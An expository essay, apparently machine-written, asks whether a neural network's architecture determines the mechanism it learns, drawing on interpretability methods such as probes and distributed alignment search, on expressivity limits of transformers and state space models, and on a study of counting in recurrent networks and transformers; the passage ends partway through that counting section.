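# Does a neural network's architecture determine the mechanism it learns?

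## The question and its terms

An artificial neural network is a program that computes an output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure usually starts the weights at random values and adjusts them, example after example, until the outputs are right. Because this procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer, researchers have to find out afterwards how the trained network gets from input to output. Two networks that reach the same accuracy on a task may do so in different ways.

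Copying a quantity is a simple case. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks of several designs to take in a row of items and then produce the same number of response symbols. Recurrent and transformer designs both passed 99% accuracy. The researchers found that the recurrent networks, which take in one symbol at a time, kept a running count that rose with each item shown and fell with each response, and stopped when the count reached zero. The small transformers, which have access to the whole sequence so far, kept no such count and instead used the input to recompute at each step whether to stop.

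Both types of network had the same task and the same kind of training data, so the difference may come from their architecture. The open question is how much architecture explains such differences in general, and how much they depend on the data, the training procedure, the task or chance.

The *architecture* of a neural network is its fixed design: its layers, the connections between them and the operations they perform. It does not include the learned weights.

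An *inductive bias* is anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner has some, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give the example of a learner who is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. One learner might guess "3,4 -> 5" by reasoning along the number line, and another might guess "3,4 -> 3" by assuming that valid strings share characters with the example. The example supports both guesses equally. Architecture is one of several sources of inductive bias. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, also list data encoding, the measure of error and the training algorithm, and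 their experiments study a network's initial weights. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, separates restriction biases, which rule out some solutions, from soft biases, which only make some solutions preferable. The claim that architecture determines the mechanism is much stronger if it means that architecture rules out other mechanisms than if it means that architecture only favours one.

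A *mechanism* is the sequence of internal computations that causes a network's output. We can tell whether a pattern of activity is part of the mechanism or merely accompanies the right answer by changing the pattern and observing the output.

### What each architecture passes from one step to the next

Most of the networks discussed here process sequences of tokens, which are single symbols such as words or pieces of words. Their architectures differ in what information about earlier tokens is available at each step.

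A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest of these architectures. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. An MLP takes a fixed-size input all at once rather than in steps, so anyone feeding it a sequence has to join the tokens into one long list of numbers. The design does not treat the second and fifth tokens as the same kind of input.

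A recurrent network reads step by step and passes on a state of fixed size. If $x_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $h_t$ the state, a list of numbers, then

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t),$$

and the network predicts the next token from $h_{t+1}$ alone. Whatever will matter later has to fit into $h$. The common kinds, GRUs and LSTMs, add gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new input to let in.

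A transformer has no such bottleneck, because every position can read directly from earlier ones. In an attention layer, each position has a query vector, which the layer compares with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The layer turns the matches into weights that add up to one and returns the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) notes that a transformer can still be written in the recurrent form, but only if its "state" includes the entire store of keys and values, which grows with every token. Transformer layers also contain MLP blocks, but these work on each position separately, so information travels between positions only through attention. Each attention layer reads the output of the layer below, so a chain of updates from position to position needs one layer per step.

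State space models return to a state of fixed size, with a more constrained update. In Mamba-2, one model of this family, the state is a matrix $S_t$, and *ReplaySSM* (2026) gives the update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top.$$

The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, scales down the old contents, and the product of the vectors $v_t$ and $k_t$ adds the new entry. The old state enters only through multiplication by $\alpha_t$, so the update is linear in it. This makes the layer somewhat less flexible than an LSTM, which computes its gates from its previous state, so that what it stores now can depend on what it stored earlier. The linear models in *When Less Memory Helps* compute a layer's gates from the layer's input, and they need at least two layers to do the same.

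### Three meanings of "symbolic or distributed"

People often distinguish two solutions by calling one symbolic and the other distributed. The distinction goes back to a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn about the human mind, which *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) restates using the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". A symbolic system represents the sentence by arranging parts in a structure, so it can also represent "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". A network that represents the first sentence as a pattern over many units is not guaranteed by default to be able to represent the second. When applied to trained networks, the distinction combines three largely unrelated contrasts.

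In one sense, "distributed" means distributed over neurons. A network may hold a value, such as a count, in the activity of a single neuron or as a pattern across many neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns. A solution that is distributed in this sense can also be symbolic. A symbolic solution is one that can be described and controlled as rules acting on variables whose values do not depend on the particular tokens, wherever the hardware keeps those values. An integer in an ordinary computer program, for example, is a variable even though it occupies many bits. Similarly, the count in the recurrent networks of Grant and colleagues lies across many neurons, but one can read it and overwrite it as a unit.

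The networks also differ in how they track a value over time. The recurrent networks have a *carried variable*, a value that they store and update at each step. The transformers use *recomputation*, deriving the needed value from the whole input each time without storing a running total. "Distributed" here means spread over positions in the input, not over neurons. Recomputation is no less rule-like than updating a carried variable. Grant and colleagues write it as a short program that gives each item shown the value +1 and each response −1, sums these values at every step, and ends the sequence when the sum is zero. A network that follows this program can be called "symbolic" as fairly as one that keeps a count.

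The remaining contrast is between abstract roles and token-specific statistics. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used sequences that follow either an ABA pattern, such as "cat dog cat", or an ABB pattern, such as "cat dog dog". A network can solve such a task with an internal marker for each token's role that stays the same whichever tokens fill the pattern. But if certain tokens appeared only as A during training and others only as B, the network can also rely on those associations. Swapping the roles at test time makes the associations give wrong answers but does not affect a solution based on roles. This contrast is the closest to the old dispute, and the definition of a symbolic solution above addresses it by requiring that values not depend on particular tokens.

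These contrasts are independent, so a network can fall on either side of each. For instance, a network could carry a count from step to step, store it across a hundred neurons, and count correctly only for tokens that appeared in training. Describing a network's solution as "distributed" therefore conveys very little without specifying what it is distributed over.

### Why accuracy cannot identify a mechanism

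Different computations can give the same outputs on all the data anyone has collected. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink tracks the size of the digit, so a network can classify the images by shape or by hue. The networks made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited single digits to break the link between hue and size, and the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, exactly as often as the outputs of a classifier using hue would.

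More data of the same kind would not have helped. Khanzadeh and colleagues explain why for systems of yes-or-no variables. If $m$ combinations of inputs to such a system's internal rules never occur in the data, then $2^m$ different models fit the data without error, and testing them on held-out data from the same source cannot distinguish them.

Unusual inputs help identify which solution a network learned only when the possible solutions would give different outputs for them. A running count and a fresh sum may give the same output for every input, since both compute the number of items left. Telling them apart then requires examining the network's internal computations.

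### Probes and interventions

The mildest way of looking inside is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. A researcher records the activity $h$ of some layer on many inputs and trains a separate, simple classifier to predict a property $y$ of the input from it:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b).$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the neurons is enough to read off the property, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, points out that activity can contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a powerful enough probe can score well by computing the property itself. A common safeguard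 is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

An *interchange intervention* tests directly whether a network uses the information in part of its activity. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, replaces part of the activity on the base input with the corresponding activity from the source, and lets the network finish its computation. If the replaced part held the count, the network should continue as if the count were the source's, with everything else unchanged. Grant and colleagues tried this on an LSTM with 20 neurons. Two of the neurons followed the count closely enough to see by eye, but they did not by themselves hold the count the network used. Transferring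 their activity produced the behaviour expected from a transferred count in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors showed no consistent pattern.

The trouble in that case may lie in the choice of whole neurons as the thing to swap. If a network stores a variable as a pattern over many neurons, the swap has to move the pattern and leave the rest of each neuron's activity in place. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, does this by rotating the activity into new coordinates, swapping there, and rotating back:

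$$h^{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q\,h^{\text{base}} + D\,Q\,h^{\text{source}}\big).$$

$Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, so it turns the space of activity without stretching it. $I$ is the identity matrix. $D$ has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates taken from the source and zeros everywhere else.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

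$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and the answer is "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero. The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is just the input turned by 20 degrees. The network is right on all four inputs: (1,1) gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, and the other three give negative numbers.

The hypothesis is that the network implements a program with two variables, $V_1$ for the first input and $V_2$ for the second, whose output is "$V_1$ and $V_2$". The test uses (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. In the program, overwriting $V_1$ with the source's value turns the base into "1 and 1", which is true. If neuron $h_1$ stores $V_1$, the equivalent change in the network is to overwrite $h_1$ with its value from the source. The base state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source state is (0.60, 1.28), so the swap gives (0.60,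 0.94). The network then computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false, so its output doesn't match the program's.

DAS uses a rotation that undoes the 20 degrees:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.94 & 0.34 \\ -0.34 & 0.94 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Up to rounding, $Q$ takes the base state to (0, 1) and the source state to (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 0.08, and the network outputs "true", as the program predicts. A source of (1,0) is a stronger test, because the network outputs "false" for both the base and the source on their own. Their rotated states are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the swap again gives (1, 1), and the network outputs "true".

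Swapping the raw neuron also passes that second test (0.94 + 0.94 − 1.8 is again 0.08), so one success proves little. Researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network behaves as the hypothesised program predicts. The toy network allows sixteen pairings of base and source. For $V_1$, swapping the rotated coordinate gives the predicted result on all sixteen. Swapping the raw neuron does so on fifteen, an IIA of 0.94, so a wrong alignment can still score high.

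In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. The researcher specifies the program and the number of coordinates for each variable. With the network's weights frozen, an optimiser then adjusts $Q$ so that the network's outputs after a swap match the program's as often as possible. The researcher evaluates the result by measuring IIA on interventions that were not used to fit $Q$.

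Geiger and colleagues applied the method to an MLP trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal. The correct answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but false for (A, B, C, C). They looked for two variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal". In the first layer, a brute-force search for the best assignment of these variables to groups of whole neurons reached an IIA of 0.60. With a rotation, the IIA reached 1.00. The plain MLP had learned two yes-or-no variables and stored them across its neurons, so a mechanism can be both symbolic and distributed over neurons.

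A perfect IIA also does not settle whether a variable is abstract. Geiger and colleagues therefore tested whether the part of the activity that held "left pair equal" would break down further into a record of which objects were present. It did not, as the attempt scored 0.51, about chance. They repeated the test on BERT, a transformer language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A variable for "this word entails that word" also aligned perfectly, but it broke down almost completely (0.97) into the identities of the two words, so BERT had stored the pair of words rather than the relation between them.

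DAS can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues could raise the IIA even on an untrained network that performed at chance, once its hidden layer was far larger than the input, because so large a space contains some usable direction by accident. Maps more flexible than a rotation increase this risk. A swapped state may also be one the network never enters on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed examples in which such a state activates pathways that are idle in normal operation, yet produces exactly the behaviour the hypothesis predicts.

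### What might decide the mechanism

Suppose the interventions are sound and two networks really do compute the same answer differently. There are five candidate explanations.

The architecture may be responsible for the mechanism a network learns, because it makes some mechanisms impossible. For example, Grant and colleagues prove in their counting study that a transformer cannot carry a running value through more updates than it has attention layers.

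The training data may matter more than the architecture. Li and Webb reach this conclusion after finding the same signs of role-based computation in ordinary transformers, modified transformers and MLPs, provided the data were diverse enough.

A third possibility is that the training procedure, including the starting weights, determines the mechanism. Bencomo and colleagues found across 430 trained models that well-chosen starting weights reduced performance differences between architectures and sometimes removed them.

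The task can affect which mechanism a network learns even when the architecture stays the same. When Grant and colleagues used a single token for both the items and the responses, they could no longer find a clean count in their GRUs using a rotation.

Finally, chance can affect which mechanism a network learns. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which training runs that started from the same early checkpoint and differed only in random noise could still reach solutions with no easy path between them. If mechanisms vary that much from run to run, we can't learn anything about architecture by comparing one trained transformer with one trained recurrent network.

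## How an architecture can rule out or favour a solution

A theorem can prove that an architecture rules out a solution because no choice of weights can represent it. But if the architecture can represent two solutions, it takes many training runs to show that training finds one far more often than the other.

### Ways to compute parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare it to a light switch that a 1 flips and a 0 leaves alone. A network that reads the string step by step needs to remember only one bit, the current position of the switch. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, that bit takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1.

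Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, write this as a recurrence on a single number that starts at zero:

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t), \qquad a(0)=1,\; b(0)=0,\; a(1)=-1,\; b(1)=1.$$

A 0 leaves $h$ unchanged, and a 1 turns $h$ into $1-h$.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single transformer layer can get the same answers without flipping a bit. If attention weights all positions so far equally, it returns the averages 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 for the same string. Together with the position numbers, these give the counts 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the MLP block maps odd counts to 1 and even counts to 0. Each position recomputes its count from the input so far instead of updating a one-bit state carried from the previous position.

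Grazzi and colleagues point out that a recurrent network could also use the count by keeping a running sum in its state. Its output stage can then test whether the sum is odd. This solution is less efficient because the state needs more storage as the string grows, and the output stage has to learn a function that alternates with each additional 1.

### What a fixed number of layers excludes

Parity belongs to a large family of tasks. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol:

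$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

A recurrent network can simulate any such automaton by learning $\delta$ and applying it once per symbol. A transformer could use one layer per step, but transformers usually have far fewer layers than their inputs have tokens. Liu and colleagues asked how few layers are enough. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the input length.

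They proved that a shortcut always exists. Each symbol corresponds to a function from states to states, which for parity is either "flip" or "leave alone". One layer can combine the functions of neighbouring symbols in pairs, the next can combine the pairs into fours, and so on, so eight bits take three layers and a thousand bits take ten. For many automata, including parity, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. These automata, called solvable, break down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be reset.

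The standard example of an automaton that does not break down in this way tracks five balls as pairs of them change places. Its updates form the group $S_5$ of all permutations of five objects. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and a width that grows only polynomially with the input length, cannot simulate such an automaton at every length. The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which most researchers believe but no one has proved. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve the problems in TC⁰, while NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length.

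State space models look as if they should escape this limit, since they pass a state from step to step. Merrill and colleagues proved that the usual kinds do not. If $A_i$ is the matrix that multiplies the old state at step $i$, and $B_i$ the one that multiplies the new input, the update and its unrolled form are

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \big(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\big) B_j x_j.$$

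In S4, an early state space model, $A_i$ is the same at every step. In Mamba it depends on the token but is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others. In both cases, circuits of fixed depth can compute the products of these matrices, which puts the models in TC⁰ along with transformers. An ordinary recurrent network does not have this limit because it applies a nonlinear function at every step.

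Merrill and colleagues then trained networks on three groups with 60 elements each. In the first, addition modulo 60, the order of the inputs does not affect the result. In the second, $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, order matters, but the group is solvable. The third, $A_5$, contains half the permutations of five objects and is not solvable. A one-layer recurrent network learned all three at every length tested. On $A_5$, the transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, as the theory predicts.

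These architectures also needed more layers on $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, which fixed-depth circuits can solve. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether the architectures cannot express a fixed-depth solution or training fails to find it. For transformers, the constructions of Liu and colleagues suggest that training fails, since they give a fixed-depth solution for every solvable automaton. But the width they require can grow exponentially with the number of states, so a transformer of ordinary size may still be unable to represent them.

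All of these results concern whether a network can perform a task. Grant and colleagues, however, proved that a network can update a carried variable at most once per attention layer, which rules out one mechanism but leaves the task solvable by another. A shallow transformer therefore cannot find the parity of a long string by flipping a bit step by step, but it can compute the parity another way.

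### What a fixed-size state excludes

Copying a string favours transformers, and here the limit depends on no conjecture. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, consider any model that compresses its input into a state with $|S|$ possible values. It can produce at most $|S|$ different outputs, but there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols. Its error rate on random strings is therefore at least

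$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}.$$

A model with a ten-bit state can copy at most 6% of three-letter strings correctly, because the state has only 1,024 possible values and there are 17,576 such strings. The same argument applies to LSTMs and Mamba because it doesn't depend on how the state changes.

A two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size. It finds where the last few symbols it has written appear in the original, then outputs the symbol that came next. This method fails only where that sequence of symbols occurs more than once. Jelassi and colleagues found that trained transformers also failed to copy strings that contained long repeated sequences.

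In these experiments, the transformers and Mamba models had about 160 million weights each. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. In another test, all the networks learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters, but the accuracy of Mamba and an LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings became longer.

The theorem does not explain that sudden drop. Fifty random letters carry about 235 bits, which fit in eight 32-bit numbers. Jelassi and colleagues note that a state of 1,000 such numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The fixed-state networks probably had enough room for somewhat longer strings but had not learned to use it.

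### How new update rules moved the limits

Mamba also fails at parity, although parity lies inside TC⁰. This failure comes from a separate limit, which concerns the eigenvalues of its state-transition matrix, the factors by which the matrix stretches or flips certain directions. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved the limit for diagonal matrices in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, and Grazzi and colleagues extended it to others.

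If the input consists only of ones, a linear model applies the same matrix at every step. When none of that matrix's eigenvalues is negative or complex, the state either converges or grows steadily, and with finite precision it eventually stops distinguishing odd steps from even ones. Parity has to alternate, which requires a factor like the −1 in the recurrence above, but Mamba's standard design allows only factors between 0 and 1.

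Grazzi and colleagues replaced each factor $s$ by $2s-1$, which widens the range to −1 to 1. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 40 to 256, scoring chance as 0 and perfect performance as 1. In the best of three runs, Mamba's score on parity rose from 0.000 to 1.000. Counting modulo 3 requires cycling through three values. A flip alternates between only two, but two successive reflections make a rotation, which can cycle through three. DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model whose matrices can reflect the state, improved from 0.314 to 0.971 on modular arithmetic without brackets once its eigenvalues could be negative. Mamba, whose matrices remained diagonal, reached only 0.241.

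*Mamba-3* (2026) uses complex-valued factors, which act as rotations, to improve state tracking. *Complex KDA* (2026) adds rotations to another linear recurrent model and matches the original's language-modelling performance at 1.3 billion weights. It also proves that one layer of the new design still cannot track $S_5$ if the update never enlarges the state and the state takes only finitely many values. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) concludes that newer linear recurrent models can track states that transformers cannot, but that their bounded state still restricts recall, so it combines them with attention. The claim that "state space models" cannot track state is therefore true only of particular update rules.

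A network that can represent a solution may still fail to carry it out accurately over long inputs. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) shows why this is a problem for models whose update is linear in the state plus a constant. In the parity recurrence, suppose the state is 0.1 when it should be 0. An input of 1 changes it to 0.9 and another changes it back to 0.1, so the error never shrinks. Chung and colleagues prove that the same holds for any such model that preserves its states exactly. Small errors from each step can then add up until the states become indistinguishable. A nonlinear update can reduce the error by moving 0.1 towards 0 and 0.9 towards 1.

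The networks were trained on sequences of up to 60 symbols. For parity and for permutations of three objects, the table gives the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which the best configuration of each network kept its accuracy at 90% or above. AUSSM is a state space model whose updates are rotations, and "Negative Mamba" is Mamba with negative factors allowed.

| Network | Parity, one layer | Parity, two layers | Permutations, one layer | Permutations, two layers |
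|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | not learned | 60 | not learned | not learned |
| Mamba-3 | 200 | 300 | not learned | 60 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 | not learned | not learned | not learned |
| Negative Mamba | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Simple nonlinear recurrent network | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

AUSSM's parity results are hard to explain by what the model can represent. A one-layer version solved parity on sequences of 1,000 symbols, but the two-layer version did not learn the task even at the training lengths.

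### What untrained networks favour

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks to separate the influence of the architecture from that of training. They gave MLPs random weights, fed them a grid of points and measured how complex the resulting functions were. Their main measure was frequency, which is low for a function that varies smoothly and high for one that changes back and forth over short distances.

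The result depended strongly on the activation function, the nonlinear function each neuron applies. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, nearly all random networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With the S-shaped function tanh, a Gaussian or a sine, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Part of the reason is that doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so larger weights and biases rescale the function without making it more jagged. Layer normalisation, which keeps activity in a standard range, and residual connections, which let activity bypass a layer, also favoured simplicity, while width made no difference.

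A ReLU network can still represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling is unlikely to find. Training by gradient descent can find them, so Teney and colleagues also trained networks to add several integers and decide whether the sum's remainder after division by $M$ fell in the lower part of its range. A smaller $M$ makes the answer alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks solved the task for $M=10$. For $M=7$ and $M=4$, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs, while some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after tuning.

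Parity is an extreme case of such a task for a network that receives the whole string at once, because changing any single bit changes the answer. The task is much simpler for a recurrent network, which only has to learn how to combine one stored bit with one new bit. That rule is a table of four entries, and the network's design repeats it for every bit in the string.

A follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used an optimiser to design the activation function. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, this brought almost no gain over ReLU. For addition modulo 27, the optimiser produced a wave-like function that made networks learn about ten times faster.

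One of the follow-up's experiments tested which of two cues a network uses. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and either was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit alone and scored at chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the networks rely more on them, but with long enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler digits. The activation function was also optimised using validation data in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the design already contained some information about the desired solution.

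### A solution that one design can express but rarely finds

The clearest comparison of what a design can express with what it learns comes from symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits numerical data. Gupta and LaGrow (2026), in *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression*, built formulas from a single operation,

$$\mathrm{eml}(a,b) = e^a - \ln b,$$

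arranged in a tree with three levels. Training adjusts soft choices about what enters each node, and a final step makes every choice definite, which leaves a formula. The researchers counted a run as a success only if it recovered the target formula exactly.

Two of their designs differ in where the variables can enter. In the design called V16, $x$ and $y$ enter only at the bottom of the tree, and each higher input is either the constant 1 or the result from below. The design called Eq. 6 offers the same options and also lets $x$ enter at every level. Eq. 6 can therefore express every formula that V16 can. One of the targets was

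$$\mathrm{eml}\big(1,\ \mathrm{eml}(\mathrm{eml}(x,y),\,1)\big) = e - e^x + \ln y.$$

The two designs, V16 and Eq. 6, each did better on a different target. V16 recovered one target in 99.6% of 256 runs, while Eq. 6 recovered it in none of 64. On the other, which simplifies to $e^e/(e^y - \ln x)$, Eq. 6 succeeded in every run and V16 in 17%.

Gupta and LaGrow suggest that Eq. 6 fails on the first target because $x$ has many routes into the tree and receives most of the training signal, leaving too little for $y$. Measurements only partly support this explanation. In the failed runs, the training signal was 1.58 times as strong for $x$ as for $y$, but V16 succeeded on the same target with a higher ratio of 2.31.

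The designs also started from different initial weights. Eq. 6 used small random values, following the paper that introduced it, while V16 used four other schemes. When Gupta and LaGrow gave V16 the starting weights of Eq. 6, on a target built from a similar operation, its success rate fell from 84.4% to zero. They did not run Eq. 6 from V16's starting weights, so the contrast on the first target may come from the architecture, the initialisation or both. The contrast still shows that training can fail to find a solution that the architecture can express.

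In another case from the study, V16 failed because it could not represent the solution. The current through a diode follows a law that reduces to $e^x - 1$, or $\mathrm{eml}(x, e)$. Eq. 6 recovered this formula in 18 of 32 runs and V16 in none. The formula needs $x$ itself as an input to the top node, and no smaller tree in V16 equals $x$. A success rate of zero is therefore not enough to tell whether a solution is impossible or merely unlikely.

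### What each argument predicts

If an architecture cannot represent a solution, every run should fail to find it, whatever the data, starting weights or training method. If the limit depends on input length, the model should start failing once inputs are long enough, and extra layers or a larger state should increase the length it can handle. If the architecture can represent a solution but training disfavours it, some runs may find it, and the success rate should change with the activation function or the starting weights. Testing whether training disfavours a solution takes many runs in which only one factor varies.

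Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, including the one for $S_5$, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. Their theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, and pairwise combination covers 100 symbols in seven rounds, so the result is consistent with the theorem. Training was unstable, so someone who ran it only once could have inferred a limit that does not exist.

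An impossibility proof rules out some mechanisms but usually leaves several that a successful network could be using. To compute parity, for example, a transformer could count the ones or combine the bits in pairs, and a recurrent network could track a single parity bit or a running sum. The complexity measures of Teney and colleagues cannot distinguish between these mechanisms, because the measures describe only the function from input to output.

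Liu and colleagues looked for signs of counting in their parity transformers. The number of ones in 100 random bits is nearly always between 35 and 65, so a network that counts would get little training on other totals. The transformers' accuracy fell on strings with rare totals, while an LSTM's remained perfect. This supports the idea that the transformers count, but the evidence comes only from their outputs. Liu and colleagues do not claim that trained transformers follow the constructions in their proofs.

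Transformers trained to write out intermediate states, with attention biased towards recent positions, kept perfect accuracy on unusual totals and on longer strings. Each step can read the state written by the previous one, so the number of layers limits the number of updates only when a transformer must answer in a single pass.

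## Counting in recurrent networks and transformers

Several earlier examples came from the counting study by Grant and colleagues. Its full results show which differences between recurrent networks and transformers come from the architecture and which come from the task.

### The task and the networks

Each sequence contains a start token, between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens (D), a trigger token (T), as many response tokens (R) as D's, and an end token. The task comes from experiments with people whose language lacks words for exact numbers. No token stands for a number, and the networks learned only by predicting the next token, so they received no label for the quantity they had to track. The researchers left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training and tested the networks on them.

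The task has several versions. In the multi-object version, each D is one of three different tokens, chosen at random. The single-object version has only one kind of D. In the same-object version, one token serves as both D and R, and its role depends on whether it comes before or after the trigger.

These versions allow a shortcut, because a model can get the number of items from the trigger's position. The researchers therefore made variable-length versions for some of the transformers, in which each token before the trigger had a 20% chance of being a filler token that is not included in the count.

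The recurrent networks were GRUs and LSTMs with one recurrent layer, usually with 128 neurons. The main transformers had two layers with one attention head each. Some used rotary position encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors so that attention can depend on the distance between tokens. Others had none. The researchers trained five networks for each condition and analysed those with accuracy above 99%.

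### Three programs with the same outputs

Grant and colleagues considered three programs that solve the task. The up-down program keeps a single count, which rises by 1 for each D and falls by 1 for each R. It also stores the phase (whether the trigger has appeared), because a count of 2 can mean either that two items have been shown or that two responses are left. The two-count program counts the D's and R's separately and stops when the counts are equal. The summing program, described earlier, stores no total. At each step, it goes through the whole sequence again, adding 1 for every D and subtracting 1 for every R.

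For the sequence D D T R R, the programs work as follows:

| Token read | Up-down: count | Two-count: D's, R's | Summing | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | D or T |
| D | 2 | 2, 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | D or T |
| T | 2 | 2, 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | R |
| R | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1 | R |
| R | 0 | 2, 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0 | end |

The programs always produce the same outputs, but they would respond differently to an intervention. Suppose a network has read D D T R, so one response is left, and a researcher overwrites a stored number with a 3. If the network uses the up-down program, that number is the count of responses left, and it should produce three more R's. If it uses the two-count program and the overwritten number is the count of D's, it should produce two more. If it uses the summing program, there is no stored total to overwrite, so it would recompute the total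 from the tokens at the next step and stop after one more R, as before.

### A single count in the recurrent networks

The researchers used DAS to look for these variables in the states of the recurrent networks. With a rotation as the alignment, they found the following interchange intervention accuracies:

| Network and task | Up-down: count | Two-count: D's | Two-count: R's |
|---|---|---|---|
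| GRU, multi-object | 0.946 | 0.481 | 0.417 |
| LSTM, multi-object | 0.993 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| GRU, same-object | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.402 |
| LSTM, same-object | 0.958 | 0.860 | 0.801 |

On the multi-object task, the up-down program fits both kinds of network much better than the two-count program does. The phase aligns about as well as the count. A plot of a GRU's state along the two directions in which it varies most shows a similar pattern. Each D moves the state one step along a line, the trigger shifts it sideways, and each R moves it back along a parallel line.

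The GRUs trained on the same-object task are different. In the plot of one such network, the trigger sends the state back to the start of a parallel line, and the responses then move it in the same direction as before, in steps whose size depends on how many items there were. Grant and colleagues wrote another program to match this behaviour. It always covers a distance of 20 after the trigger, so it takes two steps of 10 after two items and five steps of 4 after five items. This program reached an accuracy of only 58.1%, so it is at best a rough description of what the network does. A more flexible linear map does recover a count from these GRUs, but it fits the two-count program almost equally well.

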